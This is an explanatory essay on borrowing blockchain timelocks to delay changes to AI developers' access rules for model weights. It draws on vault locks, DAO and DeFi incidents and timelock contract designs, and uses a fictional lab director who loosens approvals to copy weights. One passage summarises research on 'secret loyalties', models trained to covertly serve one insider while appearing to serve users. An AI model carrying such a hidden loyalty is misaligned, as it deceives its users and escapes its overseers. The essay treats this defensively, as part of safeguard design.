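# Delaying changes to access rules at AI developers: what blockchain timelocks teach

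## What a timelock is and why access rules might need one

A timelock stops an approved change from taking effect until a set time has passed. Blockchain projects use timelocks to delay changes to their own rules, and AI developers could use them to delay changes to the rules on who may use or copy an advanced model. The idea goes back to the time locks on nineteenth-century bank vaults.

A bank's time lock is a clockwork device on the inside of the vault door. Nobody can open the door until the hour the bank has set, not even people who hold the key or know the combination. A bank might set the lock on Friday evening for Monday morning. Time locks existed by 1831, but American bankers were at first reluctant to buy a lock that barred "friend as well as foe", in the words of Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. They changed their minds after a series of robberies in the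 late 1860s in which gangs kidnapped bank managers.

Those robberies exposed a weakness in the combination lock, which protects a vault only while the person who knows the combination keeps it secret. Judge Shipman told the story in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank*, an 1881 patent case before the federal circuit court in Connecticut. The "masked burglaries" that began in 1866 had proved that burglars could get a combination out of its holder by threats or violence. The lockmaker James Sargent responded by putting two independent locks on one set of bolts. The combination lock guarded the vault during the day. At night the time lock held the same bolts until a set hour in the morning, so that the right combination was still necessary but no longer enough. In Great Barrington, Massachusetts, burglars who had forced the opening of the combination lock heard the time lock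 ticking and gave up. (The Supreme Court later held Sargent's patents invalid, which bears on who could own the invention and leaves the account of how it worked untouched.)

In a robbery of this kind, a genuine officer dials the genuine combination, so a better combination lock would have made no difference. Unlike a password or an approval, a delay constrains people who hold valid authority, whether they act under threat or for their own ends. The drawback is that an honest banker who needs something from the vault on Sunday also has to wait.

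The vault lock opens at a fixed hour, no matter who asks. Blockchain timelocks are closer to a later kind of safe, where the wait begins when someone asks to open it. The American patent *Time-lock attachment*, on Google Patents, proposes that a bank keep its reserve cash during business hours in a safe that takes, for example, half an hour to open. A cashier then can't open the safe quickly enough to be of use to a robber.

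### Using access and changing the rules of access

In early time locks, the person who wound the clocks could also reach the parts that set the opening hours. Emory Stockwell's 1876 patent addressed the danger that this person might change the hours, by accident or by fraud. It described a locked cover with holes through which a clerk could wind the clocks, but reaching the settings required a separate key. Judge Shipman found the cover too obvious to count as an invention, but it did separate two powers that are easy to confuse: operating a lock under its existing rules and deciding what those rules are.

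An access policy is the set of rules for who may use, change or copy a model or system, and with whose approval. A person uses access when she opens a file that the policy allows her to open, and changes the policy when she alters the conditions that everyone, including her, must meet from then on.

A fictional AI lab's most valuable possession is the weights of its newest model, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. The lab's access policy requires two approvals before anyone reads the weights. A director proposes letting one team read them with only one approval, because the team works odd hours and loses time waiting for a second approver.

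Banks also knew the two-approval rule. The Hagley Museum has a piece from a Sargent patent of December 1868 for a door with two locks set to different combinations. Sargent explained that if two people each held one combination, neither could open the safe without the other.

The director's proposal is a loosening, a change that gives someone more access or removes a check. A tightening does the opposite. The proposal may be innocent, but suppose the director wants a private copy of the model. Under the existing policy, a team member who asks to read the weights has to persuade or deceive two approvers. The proposal would reduce that to one, and if that approver is the director, the director and one loyal subordinate can take the weights.

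Neither of them has to break in or forge anything. The lab's software checks the request against the current policy, finds the one approval it now requires, and opens the file. The log records a permitted read, so staff who search it for violations will find none. The director could then restore the old rule the same evening, and anyone who checked the policy the next day would see the usual two approvals required.

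The protection that the two approvals give therefore depends on how hard it is to change the rule requiring them. Requiring three approvals would add no protection against a director who can remove the requirement. A delay likewise gives no protection if the people it is meant to restrain can set it to zero, a weakness that mattered in the 2026 attack on the trading platform Drift.

### Power grabs at an AI developer

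A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to gain control they have no legitimate claim to. At an AI developer, the aim would be to control a very capable model, and the people best placed to do that already work there.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, examine how attackers might secretly tamper with frontier models and single out executives as insiders who warrant particular scrutiny. Their main worry is a "secret loyalty", in which someone trains a model to persistently serve that person's interests while appearing to serve its users. A chief executive or chief technology officer with such a model could automate influence campaigns or set AI agents to work for private ends. Banerjee and Aarne argue that ordinary controls constrain senior leaders less than other staff, because leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access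 as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them. The director in the fictional lab needs only a modest form of each advantage: the standing to propose the change, a plausible reason, and colleagues who would rather not object.

This argument is about opportunity, and Banerjee and Aarne's precedents for it are Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which show company leaders getting round internal checks but don't involve AI models. They rate insider attacks in general as moderately likely and consider nation-states the most likely attackers. They also judge that current models lack the abilities a sophisticated secret loyalty would require, though models may soon acquire them. They warn about junior engineers too, who handle training data and weights every day and are less visible than executives. A delay on policy changes does little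 to stop an engineer from misusing access she already has. It is aimed at people who would have to change a rule before they could carry out an attack, or who would find the attack much easier if they did.

Some of the concern comes from the top of the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. His reasons were that these companies control large data centres, train the frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He concluded that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny", which leaves open what kind of control would help.

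### Why blockchain projects adopted delays

Blockchain projects have faced a version of this problem publicly for years, with large sums of money at stake.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets or permissions and runs as written. No court or clerk is involved in carrying out its terms, so any account that the program allows to move money can do so.

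A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose decisions are voted on and carried out through smart contracts. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that these bodies hold more than $30 billion. A DAO cannot give each person one vote, because a blockchain shows only pseudonymous addresses and one person may own hundreds of them. Most DAOs instead count governance tokens, which give their holders votes much as shares do in a company. These tokens can be traded freely, so people can buy and sell authority over the DAO.

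A multisig is an account whose transactions must be signed by a set number of its keyholders, such as two of five. It's the blockchain counterpart of the fictional lab's two approvals. In its August 2021 workshop *Protect Your Users With Smart Contract Timelocks*, OpenZeppelin, a firm whose contract code many DAOs use, recommends a multisig so that one rogue developer cannot propose changes alone. The workshop demonstrates this with an account that has two owners, both of whom must approve.

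A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower takes and repays within one blockchain transaction. The lender runs little risk because a transaction either goes through as a whole or has no effect, so if the borrower fails to repay, the loan never happened. Someone with almost no money can therefore hold an enormous sum while the transaction lasts. If a DAO counts votes during that time, the borrower can hold a majority of them, which is how an attacker took over the Beanstalk protocol in April 2022.

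Two features of these systems made delays attractive. The first is automatic execution. In some DAOs, a proposal that wins its vote takes effect automatically, while in others a trusted party schedules the execution by hand. Where execution is automatic, no official is there to notice that a proposal is really a theft and decline to carry it out. A timelock restores some of the time such an official would have taken.

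The other feature is that the effects are hard to reverse. In 2016 a thief took about $50 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, from The DAO, the first DAO on that blockchain. No bank could cancel the transfer. Ethereum's users responded with a "hard fork", a change to the blockchain's rules. The change was so contentious that the original version carried on separately and still operates as Ethereum Classic. The thief exploited the organisation's code rather than winning a vote, so the episode is not evidence that a delay on approved changes would have saved the money. It does show how disruptive a remedy can be once the money has moved.

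OpenZeppelin's further reasons concern trust. Its standard example is a founder who creates more tokens than he promised, which enriches him and devalues everyone else's. If a timelock owns the project's contract, the founder can only propose such a step and must wait while others review it. Investors who object can exit by withdrawing their money before the change takes effect.

An AI lab's access policy, unlike a DAO's rules, does not usually carry itself out. Employees write the settings, and other employees could in principle refuse. But copying the weights is at least as hard to undo as a blockchain transfer. Restoring the second approval will not recover weights that the director's subordinate has already taken out of the building.

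### What the delay is supposed to buy

Now suppose the fictional lab has a timelock on its access policy. After the director's proposal gets whatever approval the lab requires, the lab publishes it, but the old rule stays in force for a fixed number of days. The objection period runs from the publication of an approved change until the change can take effect. During that period, the team still needs two approvals to read the weights.

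The first benefit is detection. Without the delay, the director could loosen the rule, do the copying and restore the old rule in one afternoon. The delay forces the director to leave the planned change visible before it takes effect, so any colleague who reads the notice can ask about it.

Colleagues can challenge the proposal by asking why this team needs an exemption and whether a second approver on night duty would solve the problem. This may delay an honest director by a few days and perhaps lead to a better rule, while a dishonest director has to defend the proposal to people who know the work before gaining anything from it.

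If argument fails, people still have time to resist the change. Someone with the power to cancel it can do so, and staff can take the matter to the board or to someone outside the company.

The attacks on Indexed Finance, a small blockchain project for managing portfolios, show how time to react before a change takes effect can help and how easily it can fall short. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that in November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying the project's governance tokens, proposed a change that would give him the remaining funds, voted for it and sold the tokens, all within the voting rules. One of the founders publicly called on holders to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Six days after the first attack, another attacker appeared with more tokens, and there were too few votes to stop him. The defenders' only remaining option was a proposal they had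 submitted a day earlier, which would have permanently locked the funds away from everyone. The second attacker settled for about $10,000. In both attacks, the time to react came from the voting period rather than a wait after approval, but it served the same purpose of letting people find out about the change and respond before it took effect.

A timelock gives people time to stop a harmful change, but they have to act themselves. OpenZeppelin warns that a timelock only announces an action before it runs, and that a malicious proposal will still go through after the delay if nobody is monitoring. The bank vault comparison is a little misleading here, because a vault's time lock could defeat burglars even if nobody noticed them. Burglars holding a bank officer captive could not wait by the door until morning, but a director will still be in her job when the objection period ends. Unless someone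 has acted by then, her team will need only one approval.

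## How a timelock works, step by step

On a blockchain, a timelock is a smart contract that stands between the people who decide on a change and the system they want to change. In OpenZeppelin's version, the TimelockController, the timelock itself makes the change after the wait, rather than the developers. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* therefore tells projects to give the timelock contract the funds, ownership and permissions involved.

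Suppose the developers of a lending platform want to raise its fee from 1% to 2%, and the platform accepts a new fee only from the timelock. The developers can no longer set the fee directly and must instead instruct the timelock to set it later. If one developer kept permission to set fees directly, she alone could change the fee without waiting.

### One change from start to finish

The TimelockController gives every change one of four states: Unset, Waiting, Ready or Done. The fee rise starts as Unset, meaning the contract has no record of it.

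The developers schedule the change by submitting an exact instruction. It contains the address of the contract to act on, any money to send along, and the function to run with its inputs, here "set the fee" and "2%". They also choose a delay at least as long as the minimum in the timelock's settings. The change is now Waiting and its timer is running. If the new fee relies on a software update, the developers can name that update as a predecessor, and the fee rise can't run until the update is Done.

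The contract identifies the change by a hash, a short string of characters computed from the instruction's content. The same content always produces the same hash. Changing a figure in the instruction from 2% to 20% produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different instruction with the same hash. The contract accepts each hash only once, so developers who want to make the same change again add a different "salt", an arbitrary value included in the computation.

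When the timer ends, the change becomes Ready, but the fee is still 1%. A smart contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction, so someone has to submit the full instruction again to execute the change. The timelock recomputes the hash and checks that a change with that hash is Ready. An instruction to set the fee to 20% would fail because its hash would match nothing on record. If the check succeeds, the timelock passes the instruction on, the fee becomes 2%, and the change is Done.

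An account with the power to cancel can return the change to Unset at any point before execution. The developers can schedule the same fee rise again the next day. The timer then restarts, and opponents have to notice the change and cancel it again.

### Who can do what

OpenZeppelin divides control among four roles. Proposers schedule changes, cancellers cancel them, and executors run the ones that are Ready. An admin decides who holds the other roles.

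Executors have the least discretion, because they can run only what a proposer has scheduled and only after the wait. A project can open this role to everyone, so no single executor can block an approved change by refusing to run it. Proposers matter much more, and OpenZeppelin's *Governance* documentation says the role should go to whoever governs the project, such as a multisig or a DAO.

By default, the first proposers can also cancel pending changes. The same documentation warns of a "proposer fight", in which a proposer cancels the change that would remove it from the role. A director with both powers could block her own removal indefinitely. The current TimelockController makes cancelling a separate role, so a project can take it away from proposers and give it to someone else.

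An admin can't run a change early, but could strip every canceller of the role and leave nobody able to stop one. OpenZeppelin's answer is to make the timelock its own admin, so that a change of roles has to go through the same scheduling and waiting as a fee rise. The minimum delay also changes only in this way. While a project is setting up the contract, a second admin account can according to OpenZeppelin assign roles without any delay, and the project should give that account's role up afterwards. Forgetting to do so leaves one account outside the timelock. The opposite mistake is to leave the contract with no proposer or no executor, which locks it, because nobody can then get any change through. (These are the powers as designed; a coding flaw that OpenZeppelin fixed in 2021 let executors escape their limits.)

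### Compound's deadline for using an approval

The original TimelockController, written for Ethereum, has no deadline for running a change. A change that nobody runs or cancels can stay Ready for years, so anyone worried about it has to keep watching.

The 2019 Timelock contract of Compound, a lending platform on Ethereum, sets a minimum delay of 2 days, a maximum of 30 days and a grace period of 14 days, according to the source code reproduced on the PulseChain blockchain's explorer. If Compound queues a change at noon on 1 March with the shortest delay, the change can run from noon on 3 March until noon on 17 March. After that, the contract rejects it as "stale". The contract identifies each queued change by a hash that includes the planned execution time, so each entry in the queue refers to a particular change on a particular date.

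The maximum delay protects against an accident. OpenZeppelin (2019) audited the contract before its release and found that a badly formed instruction could set an enormous delay or hand control to an address that nobody could use. Either mistake would have frozen the timelock, because any correction would have had to go through the timelock itself. Compound capped the delay at 30 days and required a new admin to accept the role before the old one loses it.

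Compound's contract has only one role, an admin that queues, executes and cancels changes. The admin is itself a smart contract that counts votes, so power is less concentrated than the single role suggests. According to Compound's documentation, anyone may queue a proposal that has won its vote, and anyone may execute it once the wait is over. The proposer can cancel it, but others can do so only if the proposer's voting power has fallen below the amount needed to make proposals. Token holders can't cancel a queued change just because they think it is bad, so for them the wait is mainly a chance to exit.

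The same documentation says that any change takes at least a week: two days of review, three of voting and two in the timelock. Only the last two days are an objection period, because nobody knows until the vote ends whether there is an approved change to object to. If supporters let an approval lapse, they have to submit a new proposal and wait at least another week.

OpenZeppelin has since adopted a deadline too. Its newer version for the Sui blockchain, described in the *Timelock API Reference*, adds a fifth state, Expired, for changes whose grace period has run out. This version also fixes the earliest and latest execution times when a change is scheduled, so later adjustments to the settings don't affect them. Maple Finance's lending platform, described in *Governor Timelock*, also requires execution within a set window.

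### Optimism's delay for an existing multisig

A company that already uses approvals may not want to transfer all its permissions to a new system. Optimism, which runs a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, had this problem with its multisigs. In *Timelock Guard*, Cuesta Cañada (2026) criticizes the OpenZeppelin and Compound designs for needing privileged permissions of their own and adding steps to the approval process. He also finds pending changes in them hard to see and cancel.

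Optimism's solution uses a feature of Safe, a common type of multisig. A Safe can have a "guard", a program that checks every transaction the owners submit and can block it. The owners first sign a transaction as usual. One of them then submits it to the Timelock Guard, which checks the signatures and records the transaction's full details and the earliest time it can be executed. After the wait, an owner submits the transaction to the Safe in the ordinary way. The guard blocks it if nobody scheduled it, if it is too early, or if the owners have cancelled it. The multisig keeps its money and permissions throughout.

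The two delays also have different purposes. Compound's protects users from the people in charge, whereas Optimism wanted to protect the people in charge from an attacker who has tricked them into signing something or stolen their keys. Cuesta Cañada argues that a timelock could probably have prevented the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by exposing the malicious transaction before it ran. For that to work, somebody would have had to check the queue and recognise the transaction as malicious.

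To make that more likely, the guard keeps a list of every waiting transaction with all its details. Older timelocks announce a change once, in the blockchain's log, and Cuesta Cañada reports that monitoring tools often miss such announcements. OpenZeppelin's *Governance* documentation now describes an extension that also lists scheduled operations.

At first, cancelling a transaction takes one owner's signature, because it may be hard to gather a full set of signers in a crisis. But if one signature were always enough, a thief with one stolen key could block every transaction forever. The guard therefore requires one more signature after each cancellation and goes back to one when a transaction succeeds. Optimism's *Safer Safes*, the specification for the guard, caps the requirement at the number of signatures needed to approve a transaction or the number of owners needed to block one by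 refusing to sign, whichever is lower. In a multisig that needs three of five owners, both numbers are three.

Reusing the multisig's own signatures made the guard simpler but created a weakness. In *Optimism SaferSafes Security Review*, MiloTruck and R0bert (2025) noted that the same signatures schedule and execute a transaction. If the owners ever remove the guard, an attacker who kept a copy of those signatures can run transactions that the owners had cancelled, unless the Safe has already passed those transactions' sequence numbers. The reviewers rated this a medium risk and suggested a separate signature for scheduling. Optimism kept the design, documented the danger, and instructs owners in its specification to advance the sequence number past any old signed transaction.

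The specification also excludes transactions made through a Safe's "modules", add-on programs that can act without the owners' signatures. A guard on transactions the owners sign therefore does not restrict a module, even one with wide powers.

### The rules in pseudocode

The following procedure combines parts of these designs in a form a company could use. Each line beginning with "require" stops the procedure if its condition is false. The serial number does the same job as OpenZeppelin's salt.

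```
DELAY  = 7 days
WINDOW = 3 days

schedule(change, serial, approvals):
    id = hash(change, serial)
    require enough approvers have signed this id
    require id is not in records
    records[id] = { state:     WAITING,
                    ready_at:  now + DELAY,
                    lapses_at: now + DELAY + WINDOW }
    publish change, serial, id, ready_at, lapses_at

cancel(id, person):
    require person is a canceller
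    require records[id].state == WAITING
    records[id].state = CANCELLED

execute(change, serial):
    id = hash(change, serial)
    require records[id].state == WAITING
    require now >= records[id].ready_at
    require now <  records[id].lapses_at
    records[id].state = DONE
    apply change
```

The procedure has to guarantee four things.

No change can run before its execution time, which stops the director from finishing her scheme in one afternoon. The procedure calculates that time only once, when the change is published. If it recalculated the time from the current delay setting, anyone who shortened the delay would also bring forward every change already in the queue. Optimism's specification forbids moving the time either earlier or later, because someone could also obstruct a legitimate change by repeatedly postponing it.

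The hash prevents someone from publishing a harmless change and executing another, but it protects only the content that was hashed. Suppose the published rule says that "the night team" may read the weights with one approval, and a manager can add people to the night team without going through the timelock. The number of people with easier access could then grow while the text and its hash stayed the same. The published change should therefore name the people, or changes to the team list should also go through the timelock.

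A cancelled change cannot run, so an attacker cannot wait until the objectors have left and then use the old approvals. In the pseudocode, the approvers sign an id that includes the serial number, and the procedure accepts each id only once. Reviving a cancelled change therefore requires a new serial number and new signatures. This is stricter than OpenZeppelin's timelock, which returns a cancelled change to the Unset state. Leftover signatures also cannot be used to run a change directly, because execution depends on the record and takes no signatures.

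An approval expires if it isn't used by a deadline. Otherwise, an insider could collect approvals for several plausible changes that loosen the access rules, then execute them together months later, when the approvers have changed jobs and nobody remembers the notices. The deadline also limits how long objectors must keep watching.

### The lab's change, hour by hour

At the fictional lab, ordinary company systems would take over the parts that a smart contract plays on a blockchain.

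| Part of the timelock | On a blockchain | At the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Record of changes and hashes | The timelock contract's storage | The policy repository, a store that keeps every version of the access policy |
| Permission to make the change | Held by the timelock contract | Held by the deployment system, the only software that can update the servers that check access requests |
| Clock | The time stamped on each block | A time server that the deployment system reads |
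| Proposers | A multisig or DAO | Two approvers who must both sign a policy change |
| Executor | A chosen account, or anyone | The engineer on duty, who starts the update |
| Canceller | An account with that role | The head of security, in this example |
| Admin | The timelock itself | The same procedure, so that changes to these roles also wait |

The most important safeguard is that only the deployment system can change the rule on the access servers. If an engineer could log in and edit it there, the repository's records would still be accurate, but the delay would have no effect. The clock is also less trustworthy than a blockchain's, because someone at the company controls the time server, while on a blockchain many independent computers check the time.

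The lab uses the seven-day delay and three-day window from the pseudocode, which are only illustrative. On Monday at 10:00 the director submits her proposal to let the night team read the weights with one approval instead of two. The second approver signs at 15:00. The repository records the hash and publishes the full text, with an execution time of 15:00 the following Monday and a deadline of 15:00 on the Thursday after that.

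On Tuesday at 23:20, a member of the night team asks to read the weights and has one approval. The access server still applies the old rule and rejects the request.

On Wednesday at 09:00 the director edits the proposal to cover a second team. The edited text has a new hash, and the repository has no record for it, so the deployment system won't run it. The wider version would need two new signatures and another seven days. The original proposal is still waiting, unchanged.

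On Thursday, a colleague reads the notice and objects. If the head of security agrees and cancels the change at 16:30, its status in the record becomes CANCELLED. An engineer who then tries to start the update on Monday at 15:00 gets an error, and the night team still needs two approvals.

If the head of security does nothing, the engineer can start the update from 15:00 on Monday. The deployment system then recomputes the hash, checks both times and changes the rule on the access servers. From then on, one approval is enough. If no engineer starts the update by 15:00 on Thursday, the approval lapses, and the director has to collect two new signatures and wait another seven days.

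## Choosing which changes wait and for how long

The fictional lab's seven-day delay applies to every change in its access policy, even urgent ones. If a thief stole an approver's laptop on a Tuesday, the lab couldn't cut off the approver's account until the following Tuesday, and the thief could keep using it until then.

### Loosenings wait and tightenings take effect at once

An asymmetric rule avoids this by delaying changes that loosen access and letting changes that tighten it take effect at once. If a loosening turns out to be wrong, someone may have copied the weights before the lab can restore the old rule, whereas a mistaken tightening usually means that a few people lose some days of work.

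According to Check Point Research, an attacker used an administrator's key at Infini, a blockchain finance project, to grant the same account another role, then drained about $50 million. This is the kind of loosening of access rules that most needs to wait. If new roles had taken effect only after a delay, someone might have cancelled the grant before the attacker could use it.

Apple's Stolen Device Protection applies similar reasoning to iPhones. Without it, a thief who has watched the owner type the passcode could use it to change the owner's Apple account password and lock the owner out. When the feature is on and the phone is away from familiar places such as home, changing that password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and a second scan. The owner can lock the missing phone from another device without waiting.

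Some cryptocurrency exchanges let customers limit withdrawals to an approved list of addresses. A newly added address can't receive money until a waiting period has passed, so a thief who gets into the account can't immediately send the balance to himself. Removing an address needs no wait, because it doesn't help anyone take money out.

Morpho, a lending platform on Ethereum, applies the rule to the delay itself. Users put money into "vaults", and a manager decides where each vault lends it. Morpho's *Timelock* explains that the first version of these vaults has a single delay for all protected changes. Once a vault is set up, the delay must be between one day and two weeks. The owner can lengthen it immediately but has to wait out the current delay before shortening it, so users get seven days' warning before a seven-day delay is cut to one.

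To apply the rule automatically, the lab needs a test that doesn't depend on what the proposer calls the change. Suppose its software lists everything a policy permits, with each entry naming a person, an action and the approvals required. A change counts as a tightening only if everything the new policy permits was already permitted under the old one:

```
tightening, if:  permitted(new)  is a subset of  permitted(old)
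loosening, otherwise
```

The director's proposal fails this test because "a night-team member reads the weights with one approval" appears only on the new list. A change that shuts out one team and lets in another also fails, so it has to wait. If shutting out the first team is urgent, the proposer can split the change in two.

### When removing access helps a power grab

The subset test has a serious gap, because removing people from the policy can weaken oversight. Suppose the director removes the head of security. The new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't, so the removal would take effect at once, and nobody could then cancel the director's next proposal. She could also remove approvers until only she and one loyal colleague were left. The lab would still require two approvals, but the same two people would always give them. Or she could shut out the researchers whose tests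 might reveal that someone had tampered with the model.

Each of these changes takes access away from one person and removes a check on somebody else. The lab therefore needs a second test for whether a change takes away anyone's power to approve, inspect or stop something. If it does, it should wait, even if it gives nobody new access.

Keyholders have used this kind of power against individuals. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) lists a case in which the issuer of the WLFI token blacklisted Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, over holdings of about $107 million. Freezing an address counts as a tightening under the subset test, so it would take effect at once whether the keyholders were stopping a thief or silencing a critic.

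If all such removals have to wait, someone who steals a laptop keeps its owner's access until the wait is over. When the laptop belongs to the head of security, the lab can immediately suspend his ability to read the weights but leave his power to cancel changes in place until the wait ends. The thief could then obstruct policy changes for a week, which is a nuisance, but couldn't copy the model.

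That separation doesn't work for the researchers, who can't test the model without access to it. One compromise is to let the lab suspend a single researcher immediately but make it wait to remove a whole team. The software would have to count suspensions over time, because otherwise the director could remove the team one person a day. Even then, a small team might lose the only member who understands a particular test. Since the researchers' access is both a danger and a safeguard, no simple rule can distinguish a justified suspension from a hostile one.

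If someone tightens access maliciously, the change is also slow to undo, because restoring a person's access counts as a loosening and has to wait. The lab could limit the damage by making immediate suspensions expire after a few days unless someone other than the proposer confirms them.

Even lengthening a delay can cause harm. OpenZeppelin's audit of Compound found that an enormous delay could freeze a timelock. Someone could set one on purpose to block changes that others need. In the second version of Morpho's vaults, lengthening a delay can have its own wait, which can also be set to zero.

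### Different delays for different changes

The second version also replaces the single delay with a separate one for each kind of action the vault's program can carry out. In Morpho's example, the delay is seven days for enabling a new and untested adapter (a component that connects the vault to somewhere it can put money) and one day for appointing a new "allocator", a routine change. Actions that the vault's manager considers completely safe have no delay, though this is less common in vaults that hold users' money.

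Shortening one of these delays takes as long as the delay itself. The manager must wait seven days to shorten the adapter delay and one day to shorten the allocator delay. If every delay could be shortened after one day, an attacker could get around the seven-day delay in one day by shortening it first. The manager can also set a delay to infinity, which permanently gives up the power to make that kind of change. This protects users from a later manager but also prevents changes that have a good reason.

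Setting different delays for different changes lets routine work go ahead while dangerous changes wait longer, but it also lets an attacker look for the fastest route. Suppose the lab requires a seven-day wait to reduce the number of approvals, but only a one-day wait before a new approver can start. The director can avoid the longer wait by appointing a loyal subordinate as an approver. A day later, the two of them can approve reading the weights.

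Where a route takes several changes, an attacker can usually schedule them all on the same day. The wait is then the longest of their delays rather than the sum. If there are several routes to the weights, the lab's real protection is the wait on the quickest one:

```
wait on a route   = longest delay among the changes it needs
real protection   = shortest wait among all the routes
```

If a change to the approval rule must wait seven days but a change to the list of approvers must wait only one, the lab has one day of protection, and lengthening the first delay to thirty days wouldn't help. The lab should therefore start with the outcomes it fears, such as someone copying the weights, and find every change that could lead to each one. Going through the access policy clause by clause would miss any route the policy doesn't mention.

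### UPCX and the upgrade that did not wait

In April 2025 an attacker took 18.4 million tokens, worth about $70 million, from UPCX, a cryptocurrency payments platform. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025), the platform made users wait between 24 and 72 hours to withdraw money and delayed governance proposals by seven days. But it put no such delay on administrative functions, and a single administrator's account could upgrade all the core contracts.

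An upgrade of this kind works through a proxy, a contract that keeps the same address and passes every request to a second contract containing the rules. Whoever controls the proxy can point it to a different second contract, so users send their requests to the same address but different rules apply. According to Wango and colleagues, the attacker took over the administrator's account, changed the withdrawByAdmin function to skip the withdrawal delay, and moved the tokens in one transaction.

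Other sources support the main sequence of events. Halborn, a blockchain security firm, also describes a malicious upgrade followed by a call to withdrawByAdmin, and thinks a stolen key was probably the cause. BeInCrypto quotes the security firm Cyvers as saying the tokens came from three management accounts. UPCX reported unauthorised access to a management account on 1 April and suspended deposits and withdrawals, according to CryptoSlate's *UPCX halts transactions after $70 million hack exposes vulnerabilities*.

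However, none of these reports mentions the delays on users. Halborn also describes withdrawByAdmin as built into the contract, whereas Wango and colleagues say the attacker modified it. Their paper also gives two different delays for user withdrawals, 24 to 72 hours in one place and seven days in another. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* notes that the public disclosures lack the full transaction data that might settle such questions. There is good support for the narrower lesson that someone with control of one account made an upgrade and took the money without having to wait. If users did face delays, as the paper reports, those delays restrained customers but not the most powerful account.

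At the fictional lab, the equivalent of an upgrade would be installing new software on the access servers. An engineer who can replace the program that checks requests could install one that doesn't enforce the access policy. Changes to that program therefore need to wait at least as long as the longest delay it enforces. So does any other change that would let someone bypass the policy, such as granting permission to restore a backup of the weights onto a different server.

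### The condition for a long enough delay

A delay is long enough only if people can finish responding before it runs out:

```
delay  >  time to notice + time to understand
          + time to coordinate + time to act
```

Suppose a colleague reads policy notices every two days, so a new notice may go unread for two days. She takes a day to work out what the change would allow. Reaching and persuading the head of security takes two more days, and he needs another day to check the facts and cancel the change. The total is six days, so a seven-day delay leaves one to spare. If the director publishes the notice just before a three-day holiday, the total rises to nine, and the change takes effect while she is still briefing the head of security.

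Responding to a change can take time. Blockchain users often respond by withdrawing, and some systems make them wait to do so. IPTF, in guidance on Ethereum's website, therefore subtracts any withdrawal delay from the upgrade delay. With a seven-day upgrade delay and a two-day withdrawal delay, users have five days to notice the upgrade and decide whether to withdraw.

Ethereum developers have argued over a similar condition for rollups, separate networks that process transactions and record the results on Ethereum. In "optimistic" rollups, a result stands unless someone challenges it within a fixed period, traditionally seven days. According to notes by the L2 Interop Working Group, this period was meant to leave time for a social response, in which people step in because the automatic procedure has not been enough, and was never based on the number of steps in a dispute. The group then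 asked whether about one day would be enough for less mature rollups. Its background reading included a post in which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested that one to two days might be acceptable for these rollups, with more caution for the most mature ones.

In a DAO, a longer delay can also make an attack more expensive. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that an attacker may have to hold enough governance tokens to stay above the proposal threshold throughout the delay, and the tokens could lose value during that time. A lab director waiting out a delay has no such cost.

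### How long deployed delays are

*Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) includes execution delays in its data on ten DAOs. Compound's delay was 48 hours. MolochDAO, which makes grants to Ethereum projects, had a seven-day delay, during which members who disliked a decision could leave with their share of the money.

Two days is still a common choice. Feichtinger and colleagues recorded the settings of 26 DAOs on 31 March 2024, and at least a dozen, including Compound, Uniswap and ENS, had a timelock value of 172,800. The table labels these values as blocks, the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, but they are almost certainly seconds. A delay of 172,800 seconds is exactly two days, which matches Compound's documentation, while 172,800 Ethereum blocks would take more than three weeks. If all the values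 are in seconds, the others range from zero to seven days.

The popularity of two-day delays is weak evidence that two days is enough. Feichtinger and colleagues note that new DAOs borrow designs and code from older ones, and that Uniswap, ENS and Gitcoin use contracts derived from Compound's. Many of these projects may have kept Compound's two-day minimum without measuring how fast their own members could react.

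L2BEAT, a website that tracks rollups, rates their maturity in stages and publishes the requirements in *The Stages Framework*. At Stage 1, users must have at least seven days to exit before an upgrade takes effect, unless the upgrade comes from a Security Council, a group of at least eight members of whom 75% must agree. At Stage 2, the period is at least 30 days, even for upgrades that a DAO has voted for. The only exception is for bugs that the blockchain itself has detected, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other.

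Few projects come near this standard. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined L2BEAT's data on 129 projects and found that about 86% allowed instant upgrades with no exit period. That figure gives a small experiment the same weight as a network holding billions of dollars. Still, it shows that many developers prefer to keep the power to change their systems immediately.

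### How fast people respond

The most detailed older evidence concerns emergency pauses, which let a project's operators stop some or all activity during an attack. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) covers incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain between April 2018 and April 2022. Of 183 victims, 87 had a pause function. Only 51 of those used it within 48 hours of the start of the incident, and one of them did so within the first hour.

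| Time since the incident began | Projects that paused in this period | Running total | Share of the 87 that could pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 to 6 hours | 24 | 25 | 29% |
| 6 to 12 hours | 11 | 36 | 41% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 7 | 43 | 49% |
| 24 to 48 hours | 8 | 51 | 59% |

(The original table gives higher percentages and describes them as shares of the 87 projects, but they are shares of the 51 that paused.)

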